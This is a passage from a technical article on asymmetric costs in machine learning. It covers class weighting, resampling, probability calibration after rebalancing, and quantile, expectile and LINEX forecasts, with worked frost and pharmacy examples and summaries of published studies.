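This overstates how much weighting harms a classifier. With 100 events in 10,000 cases, the small number of events limits what a method can learn with or without weights. The formula also assumes that all cases are equally noisy, but in classification the noise varies with the risk.

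Still, noise could account for some of the X-ray results. The network updated its coefficients after each batch of 16 images, and only about one batch in 21 would contain a pneumonia image. With weighted training, that image would count as much as 99 others, so most updates would be small and a few would be very large.

Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, the classical result that unweighted least squares is the most precise linear method when all observations are equally noisy. They reject it because the unweighted network would then have won without any adjustment, and it did not. This doesn't rule out noise as an explanation. Unadjusted probabilities can score badly on the weighted loss even when the network has estimated them precisely, because they are not the values that minimize that loss. The effective sample sizes don't show whether noise is the explanation either.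 Infiltration had the largest of the four X-ray classes, about 7,900, and the smallest gain from adjustment, but cats had about 5,900 and the largest gain of all.

### Networks that fit every training case

Loss weights may eventually have no effect on a network large enough to classify every training case correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this with a network that distinguished cats from dogs, using 5,000 training images of each. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with weights ranging from 256-to-1 in favor of cats to 256-to-1 in favor of dogs. The weights strongly affected the network's labels early in training, but by the end, the share of test images it labeled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weight on dogs.

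Frost forecasts show why. Suppose every frosty night in the records had an evening temperature of 3°C or lower, and every frost-free night was at 5°C or higher. The score is k times the number of degrees by which the evening is colder than a boundary temperature. Any boundary between 3°C and 5°C sorts the nights correctly, and training can always reduce the logistic loss further by raising k. For a given k, the best boundary, considering only the two closest nights, is approximately

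4 + log(R) / (2k).

With R = 10, this is 4.23°C when k is 5 and 4.02°C when k is 50. As training continues, the boundary approaches the midpoint of 4°C whatever the cost ratio, because only the positions of the nearest cases matter. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

Weights still matter in networks that stop training early. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but users normally train it for only three or four on such a task. A penalty on large coefficients also preserves some of the effect, because it keeps the coefficients from growing. In both cases, the effect of a weight of 10 also depends on the stopping time or the penalty. Deleting training images from one class,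 by contrast, had a lasting effect on the predicted labels.

Adjusting the forecast afterwards only partly avoids the problem. Moving the cutoff from 50% to 9.1% is the same as adding log 10, or 2.3, to every score. This changes few forecasts if long training has pushed most scores above 50 or below −50. The analyst then has to correct the probabilities first (see the next section) or choose the cutoff on separate data. In the pneumonia test, the best results for both methods came within the first ten epochs.

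### Overfitting and the best weight

Networks that fit every training case also tend to make more errors on the rare class on new data. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain this for linear classifiers, including the last layer of a network. They assume that each case has many features and that the cases in each class form a bell-shaped cluster. The scores of each class then follow a bell curve on new data, and the two curves overlap. During training, the classifier pushes every score that would have fallen in the overlap out to the edge of its own class, so training accuracy is perfect even though the scores of new cases still overlap.

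One simulation had 10,000 cases with 4,000 features, and 15% of the cases belonged to the rare class. Training had pushed more than half of the rare class's bell curve to the edge, so the classifier looked far better on these cases than it was. The same pattern appeared in gene-activity data, photographs and film reviews.

Their remedy is to give the rare class a wider margin, so that its training cases must lie further from the boundary. For a linear classifier that separates the training data perfectly, this has the same effect as adjusting the forecast afterwards. In the frost example, requiring a margin three times as wide for frosty nights would move the boundary from 4°C to 4.5°C. With more features, the boundary still moves without changing direction, so the analyst could get the same forecasts by training with equal margins and choosing a new cutoff.

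Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study models that have many features but cannot fit every case. This often happens in *last-layer retraining*, where an analyst keeps a finished network and refits only its last layer on a small new data set. They looked for the weight that minimizes the worst-class error, meaning the higher of the two classes' error rates. The usual choice is the class ratio, for example a weight of 4 for a class that makes up 20% of cases. Their theory assumes bell-shaped clusters and squared-error training. If π is the share of the rare class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of cases, the best weight is

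(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the class ratio, and the second corrects for *overparameterization*, having many features relative to the data. With π = 20% and one feature for every five cases (δ = 0.2), the best weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. At δ = 0.3, it is 13. Once δ reaches 0.4, no weight is large enough to make the two error rates equal.

The formula performed well on small sets of photographs. In one test, 21% of faces had straight hair and the analyst had only 20 images for retraining. Three combinations of features accounted for 99% of the variation, so Stromberg and colleagues set δ at 3/20. The formula then gave a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, which produced a much lower worst-class error.

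Their equations also make it possible to compare weighting with a simple change of cutoff. These are the error rates when π and δ are both 0.2 and the centers of the two clusters are four standard deviations apart:

| Method | Error rate, rare class | Error rate, common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, default cutoff | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Deleting common cases until the classes balance | 9.1% | 9.1% |
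| Weight of 4 (the class ratio) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Weight of 7 (the best weight) | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| No weights, cutoff moved to equalize the error rates | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Training without weights and then moving the cutoff works better than even the best weight, because the unweighted classifier finds a better direction for the boundary. For ordinary training, the error rate formula includes the factor √(1 − d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of cases. For the best weight, n is replaced by 4π(1 − π)n, the effective sample size when an analyst weights by the class ratio. This is never larger than n, so under these assumptions moving the cutoff is always at least as good as weighting. In practice, the analyst needs enough separate data to find the right cutoff.

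The goal here is equal error rates rather than the lowest expected cost, so a grower with R = 10 would need a different weight. But the formula suggests that when a model has many features relative to the amount of data, setting the weight equal to R may not produce the threshold that corresponds to R.

### When the model is too simple

The best argument for weighted training is that when a model can't fit the data well everywhere, weights can make it more accurate near the threshold, where accuracy affects decisions. Byrd and Lipton make the same point about fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, since the weights influence where the line misses.

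Suppose the grower has these records:

| Evening temperature | Nights | Frosty nights | Frost risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8°C | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| 4°C to 8°C | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Below 4°C | 100 | 80 | 80% |

With R = 10, the grower should heat whenever the evening is at 8°C or below. But suppose the model is a decision tree that can ask only one question, either "Is it below 4°C?" or "Is it 8°C or below?" Training picks the question with the lower total logistic loss:

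| Question | Ordinary loss | Loss with frosty nights weighted by 10 | Cost of errors at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4°C? | 174.8 | 732.9 | 300 |
| 8°C or below? | 183.4 | 602.4 | 180 |

Ordinary training splits the nights at 4°C, because separating the nights with an 80% risk from the rest improves the probabilities most. The tree gives the other 900 nights a risk of 3.1%, so the grower leaves the heaters off. The forecast misses 28 frosts and raises 20 false alarms, at a total cost of 300. No later adjustment can fix this, because the tree gives the same probability to nights at 6°C and 12°C. A cutoff low enough to include the 6°C nights would mean heating every night, at a cost of 892. Weighted training splits at 8°C instead and cuts the cost to 180.

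More data would not change this result, since it depends only on the proportions in the records, but a more flexible model would. If the tree could use both questions, both methods would cost 180. The result also depends on how the tree measures purity. With the square-root measure that Elkan recommended, the tree would split at 8°C with or without weights.

Operations researchers have studied the same trade-off more generally. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares estimating a model first and then choosing the best decision with training the model directly to minimize the loss from its decisions. Direct training leads to better decisions when the model is misspecified, but estimating first does better when the model is correctly specified and there is enough data.

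Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, examine what happens between these extremes. They divide the *regret*, the expected cost above that of the best possible decision, into parts. One part comes from the model's wrong assumptions and doesn't shrink as the number of cases n grows. Fitting to the cost makes this part as small as the model allows. Another part comes from noise in the estimates and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the model is right or nearly right, this second part is smaller if the model is estimated first and the decision chosen afterwards than if the model is fitted to the cost.

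Suppose the wrong assumptions add 0.01 to the regret of estimating first and nothing to that of fitting to the decision cost, while noise adds 10/n and 15/n respectively, where n is the number of cases. Estimating first is then better only with fewer than 500 cases. The example leaves out a third part of the regret, which affects only estimating first and averages out to roughly zero. The theory concerns models fitted to the decision cost, so it is only a guide to weighted logistic losses.

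Results on real yes-or-no problems fit this account. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues used nine data sets on fraud, marketing, customer loss and credit, with costs that varied from case to case. They trained three types of model with an ordinary loss, a cost-weighted loss and the expected cost itself, and tried nine ways of setting the threshold. The table gives the average savings for each combination of model and loss at its best threshold. A value of 1 would mean no costs, and 0 means no improvement on giving every case the same forecast, whichever is cheaper.

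| Model | Ordinary loss | Cost-weighted loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Training with costs helped only logistic regression, the least flexible of the three models, and only slightly. The choice of threshold mattered far more. With an ordinary loss and a 50% cutoff, the savings were only 0.06 for logistic regression, 0.12 for the neural network and 0.13 for boosting.

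Combining the two methods carelessly can save less than using one alone. In tests by Vanderschueren and colleagues, a neural network with a cost-weighted loss had savings of 0.40 at a 50% cutoff, but only 0.13 when they applied each case's cost-based threshold to its raw output. The weights had already raised the probabilities to reflect the costs, so lowering the threshold as well counted the costs twice.

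## What asymmetric training does to predicted probabilities

Weighted training raises a model's predicted probabilities in a predictable way. For a case whose true probability is p, the best score under the weighted logistic loss is log[Rp/(1 − p)], where R is the cost ratio. Software converts a score f into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which gives the output

P = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p).

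The odds of the event, p/(1 − p), come out R times too high. With R = 10, a well-fitted model gives these outputs:

| True probability | Output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 50% | 90.9% |

The weights are meant to move a case at the decision threshold of 9.1% to the software's cutoff of 50%, as the middle row shows. The class forecasts are then right, but the outputs are no longer probabilities. If the risk of frost were 6% every night, every output would be 39%, and a fruit grower who added up the outputs over 100 nights would expect 39 frosts instead of six.

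Dividing the odds by R reverses the distortion:

p = P / [P + R(1 − P)].

### Changed base rates

This formula is a special case of a result that Elkan called Theorem 2. Suppose a probability p is correct in a population with base rate b. In a population with base rate b′, the correct probability is

p′ = pr / [pr + (1 − p)s], where r = b′/b and s = (1 − b′)/(1 − b).

Suppose 1% of patients at one clinic have a disease and 2% at another. A patient whose symptoms imply a 10% risk at the first clinic would have an 18.3% risk at the second. The theorem assumes that sick patients have the same mix of symptoms at both clinics, and that healthy patients do too.

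Weighted training has the same effect as a change of base rate. With R = 10, the grower's model learns as if frost came on 39% of nights instead of 6%, and its outputs can be converted back with Theorem 2. Random undersampling has the same effect. Balancing data with a 1% base rate multiplies the odds by 99, so an output of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 8.3%. Elkan suggested that an analyst who doesn't yet know the base rate could train on balanced data and convert the outputs later.

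Class weights and random undersampling satisfy this assumption, but SMOTE does not, because its synthetic events lie between real ones. If SMOTE paired events at random, the synthetic events would have the same average as the real ones but two thirds of the variance. Pairing each event with a near neighbor reduces the spread less, but in a data set with 20 or 30 events even the nearest neighbors can be far apart. The training data then contain too many events in the middle and too few at the edges. The odds rise by a factor of more than R in some places and less than R in others, so dividing them all by one number cannot correct them.

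### Counting the costs twice

An analyst with a weighted model can compare its outputs with 50%, or convert them to probabilities and compare those with 1/(1 + R). Comparing the raw outputs with 1/(1 + R) applies the weight R twice. An output at that cutoff has odds of 1/R, so the true odds are 1/R² and the effective threshold is 1/(1 + R²). With R = 10, the grower would heat whenever the risk of frost exceeded 1/101, as if a missed frost were 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

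Suppose the risk is 3% on each of 1,000 nights. The weighted model outputs 23.6%, which is below 50%, so the grower should leave the heaters off and expect 30 missed frosts at a cost of 300. A grower who also lowers the cutoff to 9.1% will heat every night and expect 970 false alarms at a cost of 970.

The same mistake is easy to make after rebalancing. If the base rate is 1%, a classifier trained on balanced data and used with a 9.1% cutoff flags everyone whose actual risk is above 0.1%.

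### Focal loss and the multi-label asymmetric loss

Two losses popular in image recognition also distort probabilities, though neither starts from a cost ratio. Tsung-Yi Lin and co-workers introduced *focal loss* in 2017 for finding objects in photographs, where almost every region that the software examines is background. It reduces the loss on cases that the model already classifies confidently and correctly:

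−(1 − P)^γ × log P if the event happens, and −P^γ × log(1 − P) if it doesn't.

With the usual γ = 2, a background region with a predicted probability of 1% contributes one ten-thousandth of its ordinary logistic loss, so the many easy regions do not outweigh the few difficult ones.

In 2021, Tal Ridnik, Emanuel Ben-Baruch and co-workers adapted this idea to photographs that can have several labels at once. A picture might show a dog and a car but none of 78 other possible objects, so most labels are absent. Their *asymmetric loss* reduces the loss on absent labels much more than the loss on present ones. With common settings, it is

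−log P if the label is present, and −Q⁴ × log(1 − Q) if it is absent,

where Q is P − 0.05, or zero if that is negative. The name refers to the different treatment of present and absent labels. The settings come from tuning for accuracy, not from a judgment that overlooking a dog is worse than imagining one.

The relation between output and probability follows from the slopes of the loss. Let A(P) be the rate at which the loss falls as P rises when the event happens, and B(P) the rate at which it rises when the event doesn't happen. At the best output, p × A(P) equals (1 − p) × B(P), and therefore

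p = B(P) / [A(P) + B(P)].

For the ordinary logistic loss, A is 1/P and B is 1/(1 − P), which gives p = P. For focal loss with γ = 2, A(P) is (1 − P)²/P − 2(1 − P) log P, and B(P) is the same expression with P and 1 − P exchanged. These are the best outputs under the different losses:

| True probability | Logistic loss, R = 10 | Focal loss | Multi-label asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 15% | 32% |
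| 9.1% | 50% | 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 50% | 68% |

Focal loss pulls outputs toward 50%. It doesn't move the 50% cutoff, but a user with R = 10 would have to act on outputs above 30% instead of 9.1%. Under the multi-label loss, a well-fitted network never gives a possible label an output below 5%, because absent labels add nothing to the loss below that level. Real networks often overfit their training data, which pushes outputs toward 0% or 100% and can partly cancel the effect of focal loss. An analyst should therefore check the converted outputs against observed frequencies.

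### Calibration after resampling

Later clinical studies of this problem build on *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), in which van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios. The scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and base rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each of 2,000 runs per scenario, the researchers fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

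Their main measure was the *calibration intercept*, the constant that would make the forecasts right on average if added to all of a model's log-odds. It is negative when the forecasts are too high. If balancing multiplies the odds by R, the intercept should be about −log R, and the results were close to this:

| Base rate | −log R for balanced data | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
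| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Balancing never raised the median AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumors, about 20% of them malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. At a 50% cutoff, the regression trained on the original data identified only 31% of the cancers. At a cutoff of 19.2%, the base rate in the training data, it identified about 70%, and its results were similar to those from balancing.

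The ovarian data also show the harm in penalizing one type of error more heavily both in training and in the choice of cutoff. Balancing multiplied the predicted odds by 4.2, so a doctor who meant to refer women with a risk of at least 30% would have referred women with a risk as low as about 9%. At cutoffs of 30% and above, the balanced models did worse than referring nobody.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, extended the simulations to more flexible methods. They combined six learning algorithms with four kinds of resampling and an unaltered control, and tested the 30 combinations in 18 scenarios with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. Uncorrected models were always at least as well calibrated, on average, as corrected ones. The two algorithms that undersample internally overestimated risk even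 on unaltered data. At a 20% base rate, their intercepts were about −1.3, close to the −1.39 that the formula predicts.

Carriero and colleagues did find some benefits. When events were rare, every form of resampling improved how random forests and support vector machines ranked cases. At a 20% base rate, a random forest trained on oversampled data also remained well calibrated. But the same combination overestimated risk in their case study of deaths among intensive care patients.

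*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the pattern in ten real clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The team invited the creators of several published models to retrain them with only the class proportions changed. Resampling lowered the AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

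Balancing can also make forecasts too low, as it did in one of these data sets. The event was survival after hospital admission with sepsis or a related condition, and 92.6% of patients survived. By the formula, balancing lowers an average patient's predicted chance of survival from 92.6% to 50%. The Brier score rose from 0.067 to about 0.225, and the calibration intercept rose to about 2.5, the natural logarithm of 92.6/7.4.

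In an apparent exception, SMOTE improved the Brier score for cardiovascular deaths from 0.201 to 0.176. However, the original model already had an intercept of −3.30, almost as bad as balancing would normally produce. It may have been trained with class weights, in which case it was already corrected for class imbalance.

### Why tree ensembles react differently

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found much smaller effects for some methods. He trained random forests and gradient boosting models on five public data sets with between 1.9 and 70 negative cases per event. His measure was the *expected calibration error*, which sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each. These are some of his results:

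| Training data | Average of five data sets | Census incomes (3.2 to 1) | Yeast genes (70 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.123 | 0.395 |

SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average error, while undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 on the yeast data. All four methods gave the two classes equal weight, so the distortion formula predicts a large shift for each. The results probably differ because the formula describes a model that estimates risk by averaging over similar cases, whereas a fully grown decision tree keeps splitting until each final group contains only one class. Copying an event 70 times changes little in such a tree, because its group already consisted entirely of events. But deleting most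 of the negative cases leaves large areas where the tree has only events to learn from.

Liu attributes most of the damage on the yeast data to the small size of the undersampled training set, about 50 cases. As a check, he trained a random forest on another sample of about 50 cases and got an error of 0.397. But he had balanced that sample too, so he could not separate the effect of size from that of the changed base rate. The changed base rate alone could explain the whole error, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data and predicted 50% for every gene would have an error of about 0.486.

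Liu also tested the base-rate correction on gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. The average calibration error barely changed, from 0.090 to 0.096, but on the census data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that this happened because SMOTE changes the distribution of events. The small initial error on the census data suggests another reason, which is that the model may have barely reacted to the synthetic cases. Dividing its odds by the full class ratio would then make good forecasts too low.

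### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

*Recalibration* uses cases with the original base rate to fit a second, simple model that converts the first model's outputs into probabilities. It requires no assumption about how the distortion arose. The two usual methods are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression with the first model's output as its only predictor. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases, by sorting the cases by output and merging neighboring groups whenever the group with higher outputs has a lower event frequency. It can correct almost any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it needs more data than Platt scaling and gives the same probability to every case on a step.

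Platt scaling in its basic form is not quite suited to undersampling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, proved this for a base model that fits the undersampled data perfectly. If the analyst kept a share k of the negative cases, the correct conversion is

log[p/(1 − p)] = log k + log[P/(1 − P)].

Platt scaling assumes instead that the left-hand side is a straight-line function of P. With k = 0.1, a line that is right for outputs of 10%, 50% and 90% converts an output of 99% to a probability of 60%, but the true probability is 91%. Using the log-odds of the output as the predictor fixes this. Phelps and colleagues also proved that the basic form of Platt scaling can be right when the base model shifts its outputs toward 50% in a particular way. For general use, they recommend fitting a flexible smooth curve to the log-odds.

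The studies differ on how well recalibration works. Van den Goorbergh's team brought the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03 in all but one extreme case. Liu reduced the calibration error of SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and to 0.025 with isotonic regression, and concluded that a single recalibration step eliminates the damage. Carriero's team concluded that recalibration often could not restore calibration. Andersen's team left the question to future work.

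Much of the disagreement comes from what each team adjusted. Carriero and colleagues added a constant to the log-odds, which corrects forecasts that are too high on average but not forecasts that are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Oversampling and SMOTE often made forecasts too extreme as well. Liu's methods can stretch or compress the forecasts, so they can correct both problems. But he tried them only on SMOTE models, so his results do not show that they repair the much greater damage from undersampling.

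No recalibration method can restore information that the first model has lost. In one of Andersen and colleagues' clinical tests, on undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE lowered the AUC of an automated combination of models from 0.84 to 0.73. Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not reverse the order of cases, so they could not have recovered the better ranking.

It is also unclear what an analyst gains by resampling and then recalibrating. In Liu's study, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because he had to set aside 30% of the training data for the scaling. The recalibrated models had a lower calibration error than the original ones, but the originals might have improved just as much if he had recalibrated them too. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues consider the two steps worthwhile only if resampling improves the ranking. Carriero's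 team found slight improvements in ranking in a few cases, mostly with undersampled random forests and support vector machines.

After random resampling, an analyst can correct the predicted probabilities with the base-rate formula instead of fitting a second model. In July 2024, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* and tested it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected probabilities were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

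Recalibration also depends on accurate records of outcomes. In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels in nine data sets, for both training and recalibration. Platt scaling did not help a random forest under these conditions. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.147, compared with 0.057 with clean labels. This matters for outcomes such as homicide in Philadelphia, where many crimes never led to a charge. Recalibrating those forecasts would match them to the frequency of charges rather than killings.

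### Acting on forecasts that remain imperfect

A model's calibration can also deteriorate in use when the base rate changes. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) proposes a way to make repeated decisions with such a model. One of its examples is a factory that can cut its electricity use before a price spike. An unnecessary cut costs 1 and a missed spike costs 9, so cutting is worthwhile when the risk of a spike is above 10%. If the forecast is 15% but the true risk is 5%, the factory will cut its use at an expected cost of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for carrying on as normal.

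Their method builds on *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single forecast with a set of plausible outcomes. For each decision, it forms several candidate sets of different sizes by comparing the current probabilities with those the model gave to past outcomes. For each set, it estimates the probability of each outcome outside the set, adds a correction learned from earlier errors, and finds the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost. It then chooses among the sets by the estimated cost of their actions. Once the outcome is known, the method updates the corrections. It enlarges future sets if the chosen set did not contain the outcome and shrinks them slightly otherwise, so that in the long run about 10% of outcomes fall outside the chosen sets.

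The factory cuts its use if the chosen set contains a spike. If the set contains only a normal price, cutting costs 1 and carrying on has an expected cost of 9 times the corrected probability of a spike, so the factory cuts when that probability exceeds 1/9. A forecast of 15% with a learned correction of −10 percentage points gives a corrected probability of 5%. The expected cost of carrying on is then 0.45, so the factory carries on.

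Wang and colleagues tested the method on four series of decisions. They compared it with acting directly on the predicted probabilities and with a simpler method that corrects the expected cost of each action from past errors. These are the average losses:

| Decision | Predicted probabilities | Corrected action costs | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting electricity use in South Australia | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
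| Flagging consumer complaints for review | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.202 |
| Issuing air-quality advice in Beijing | 2.852 | 2.823 | 2.749 |
| Protecting against Mississippi floods | 0.834 | 0.823 | 0.769 |

Most of the gain on the first two tasks came from learning that the forecasts were too high, which the simpler method also does. The simpler method's losses were slightly higher than the conformal method's, and for Beijing and the Mississippi the difference could be due to chance. When the penalty for a missed unit of protection was three times the penalty for an unneeded one, instead of nine times, both simpler approaches did slightly better than the conformal method in Beijing.

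In the electricity data, the forecasts averaged 4.2%, but spikes occurred only 1.8% of the time. If only the base rate had changed, Theorem 2 would convert a forecast of 15% into 6.9%, below the factory's threshold. The factory could not have known the new base rate in advance, but could have estimated it from recent outcomes. The comparison included neither this correction nor Platt scaling refitted as outcomes arrived, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate method is better than ordinary recalibration.

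## Asymmetric losses for quantities

The factory that cut its electricity use before price spikes chose between two actions, but many forecasters have to produce a number. Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders infusion bags each evening for the next day. Demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 bags and a standard deviation of 20. Each bag short requires an emergency delivery costing 9, and each bag left over wastes 1. If the order is f and demand is y, the forecast error e is y − f.

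A model trained on squared error would forecast the mean, 100, and the pharmacy would run short on half of all days. It should order more, and the right amount depends on both the 9-to-1 ratio and how the cost grows with the size of the error.

### Pinball loss and quantiles

The pharmacy's costs are a fixed amount per bag, which is what *pinball loss* describes:

c_under × e if e > 0, and c_over × |e| if e ≤ 0.

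Economists also call it lin-lin loss, because it is linear on both sides. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) writes it with a single parameter τ between 0 and 1. The slope is τ for forecasts that are too low and 1 − τ for forecasts that are too high. For the pharmacy, τ is 0.9.

To find the best order, consider adding one more bag. The bag saves c_under if demand exceeds the order and wastes c_over if it doesn't. Let F(f) be the probability that demand is no higher than f. More bags are worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

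c_under × (1 − F(f)) = c_over × F(f), which gives F(f) = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

The best forecast is therefore a *quantile*, the value that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability. Here the probability is 9/10. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the pharmacy should order 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 bags. Its expected cost is then 35 a day, compared with 80 if it orders 100.

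This is the decision threshold from the yes-or-no case, applied one bag at a time. With R = 9 the threshold is 10%, so the pharmacy orders every bag that patients have at least a 10% chance of needing.

The best order is too high on nine days out of ten and too low on one, so the error counts have the same 9 to 1 ratio as the costs. The best forecast under pinball loss has this property, although matching error counts to the cost ratio was a mistake in the Philadelphia homicide forecasts. A poor forecast can also achieve the ratio, for example if a pharmacy orders 1,000 bags on nine days and none on the tenth.

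Pinball loss requires little from the data because the quantile it estimates depends only on how often demand falls below a given level. The quantile is the same whether patients need 160 or 600 bags on the busiest day.

### Asymmetric squared error and expectiles

Some costs grow faster than the error. A ward that is two bags short can borrow from its neighbor, while a ward that is 40 short may have to postpone operations. *Asymmetric squared error*, or quad-quad loss, puts different weights on squared errors in the two directions:

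w_under × e² if e > 0, and w_over × e² if e ≤ 0.

Raising the order slightly reduces the loss on a day with a shortage at a rate of 2 × w_under × the shortage. On a day with a surplus, it increases the loss at a rate of 2 × w_over × the surplus. At the best order, the two effects balance on average:

w_under × average shortage = w_over × average surplus,

where both averages run over all days and count a day without a shortage, or without a surplus, as zero. The solution is called an *expectile*. A normal distribution has no simple formula for it, but a computer finds that with 9-to-1 weights the pharmacy should order about 117 bags. The average shortage is then 2.15 bags and the average surplus 19.4, nine times as much.

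The order is lower than 126 because squaring also penalizes large surpluses heavily. A surplus of 30 bags now gives the same loss as a shortage of 10, whereas under pinball loss the surplus would have to be 90. An order of 117 is the 81st percentile here, but the same weights would give a different percentile with another distribution, so an expectile doesn't guarantee any particular chance of running short. If the costs are really 9 and 1 per bag, ordering 117 instead of 126 raises the expected cost by about 10%.

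### LINEX loss

*LINEX loss* (from "linear-exponential") is

b × [exp(ae) − ae − 1].

The factor b only scales the loss, while a controls its asymmetry. When a is positive, the loss rises exponentially as forecasts get too low and almost linearly as they get too high. A negative a reverses the two. With b = 1 and a = 0.1, the ratio between the two directions depends heavily on the size of the error:

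| Size of error | Loss if the order is too low | Loss if it is too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bags | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 20 bags | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 40 bags | 49.6 | 3.02 | 16 |

Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to f to zero gives E[exp(a(y − f))] = 1, where E denotes the average over all possible outcomes, and therefore

f = (1/a) × log E[exp(ay)].

For a normal outcome with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(ay)] equals exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), so the best forecast is

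f = μ + aσ²/2.

The pharmacy should order 100 + 0.1 × 400/2 = 120 bags.

Because the ratio varies with the size of the error, a single ratio isn't enough to choose *a*. Suppose the pharmacist says that ordering too few bags is nine times as bad as ordering too many. If she means errors of 20 bags, *a* is about 0.16 and the best order is 132. If she means errors of 40 bags, *a* is about 0.08 and the best order is 116.

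LINEX also has the strictest data requirement, because the average of exp(ay) must be finite. The log-normal distribution is a common model for prices and incomes, but under it this average is infinite for every positive a, so every forecast has an infinite expected loss.

### A bias that should move with the variance

All three forecasts are biased on purpose. If the pharmacy orders 126 bags every day, its errors will average about −26. Granger proposed adding a constant bias to an ordinary forecast. In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1994), Christoffersen and Diebold worked out the best forecast under general losses, with exact solutions in two leading cases and numerical methods for the rest. In a later version (1997), they stress that the best amount of bias generally changes over time, because it depends on features of the distribution beyond the mean, such as its variance.

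The formulas above show how the pharmacy's safety margin should change if demand becomes more or less predictable while its mean stays at 100:

| Standard deviation | Pinball, 9 to 1 | Squared, 9 to 1 | LINEX, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 26 | 17 | 20 |
| 40 | 51 | 34 | 80 |

The first two margins double when the standard deviation doubles. The LINEX margin quadruples, because it is proportional to the variance.

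A constant margin can be costly. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 on half of all days and 30 on the other half, and the pharmacy knows the evening before which kind of day is coming. Under pinball loss, it should add 13 bags before a calm day and 38 before a volatile one, at an average cost of 35. The best constant margin, about 26 bags, is too large on calm days and too small on volatile ones, and raises the average cost to 42.

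Christoffersen and Diebold use the example of a GARCH process, a standard model of financial returns in which large movements tend to follow large movements. The expected return is the same every day regardless of past returns, so the best forecast under squared error never changes. Under asymmetric loss, the best forecast changes with volatility. If returns average zero and their standard deviation rises from 1% to 3%, the best forecast under a 9-to-1 pinball loss rises from 1.3% to 3.8%. In the 1997 version, they add that the best forecast is generally not a linear function of the predictors, even if the mean is.

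### Berk's case for asymmetric forecasts of crime

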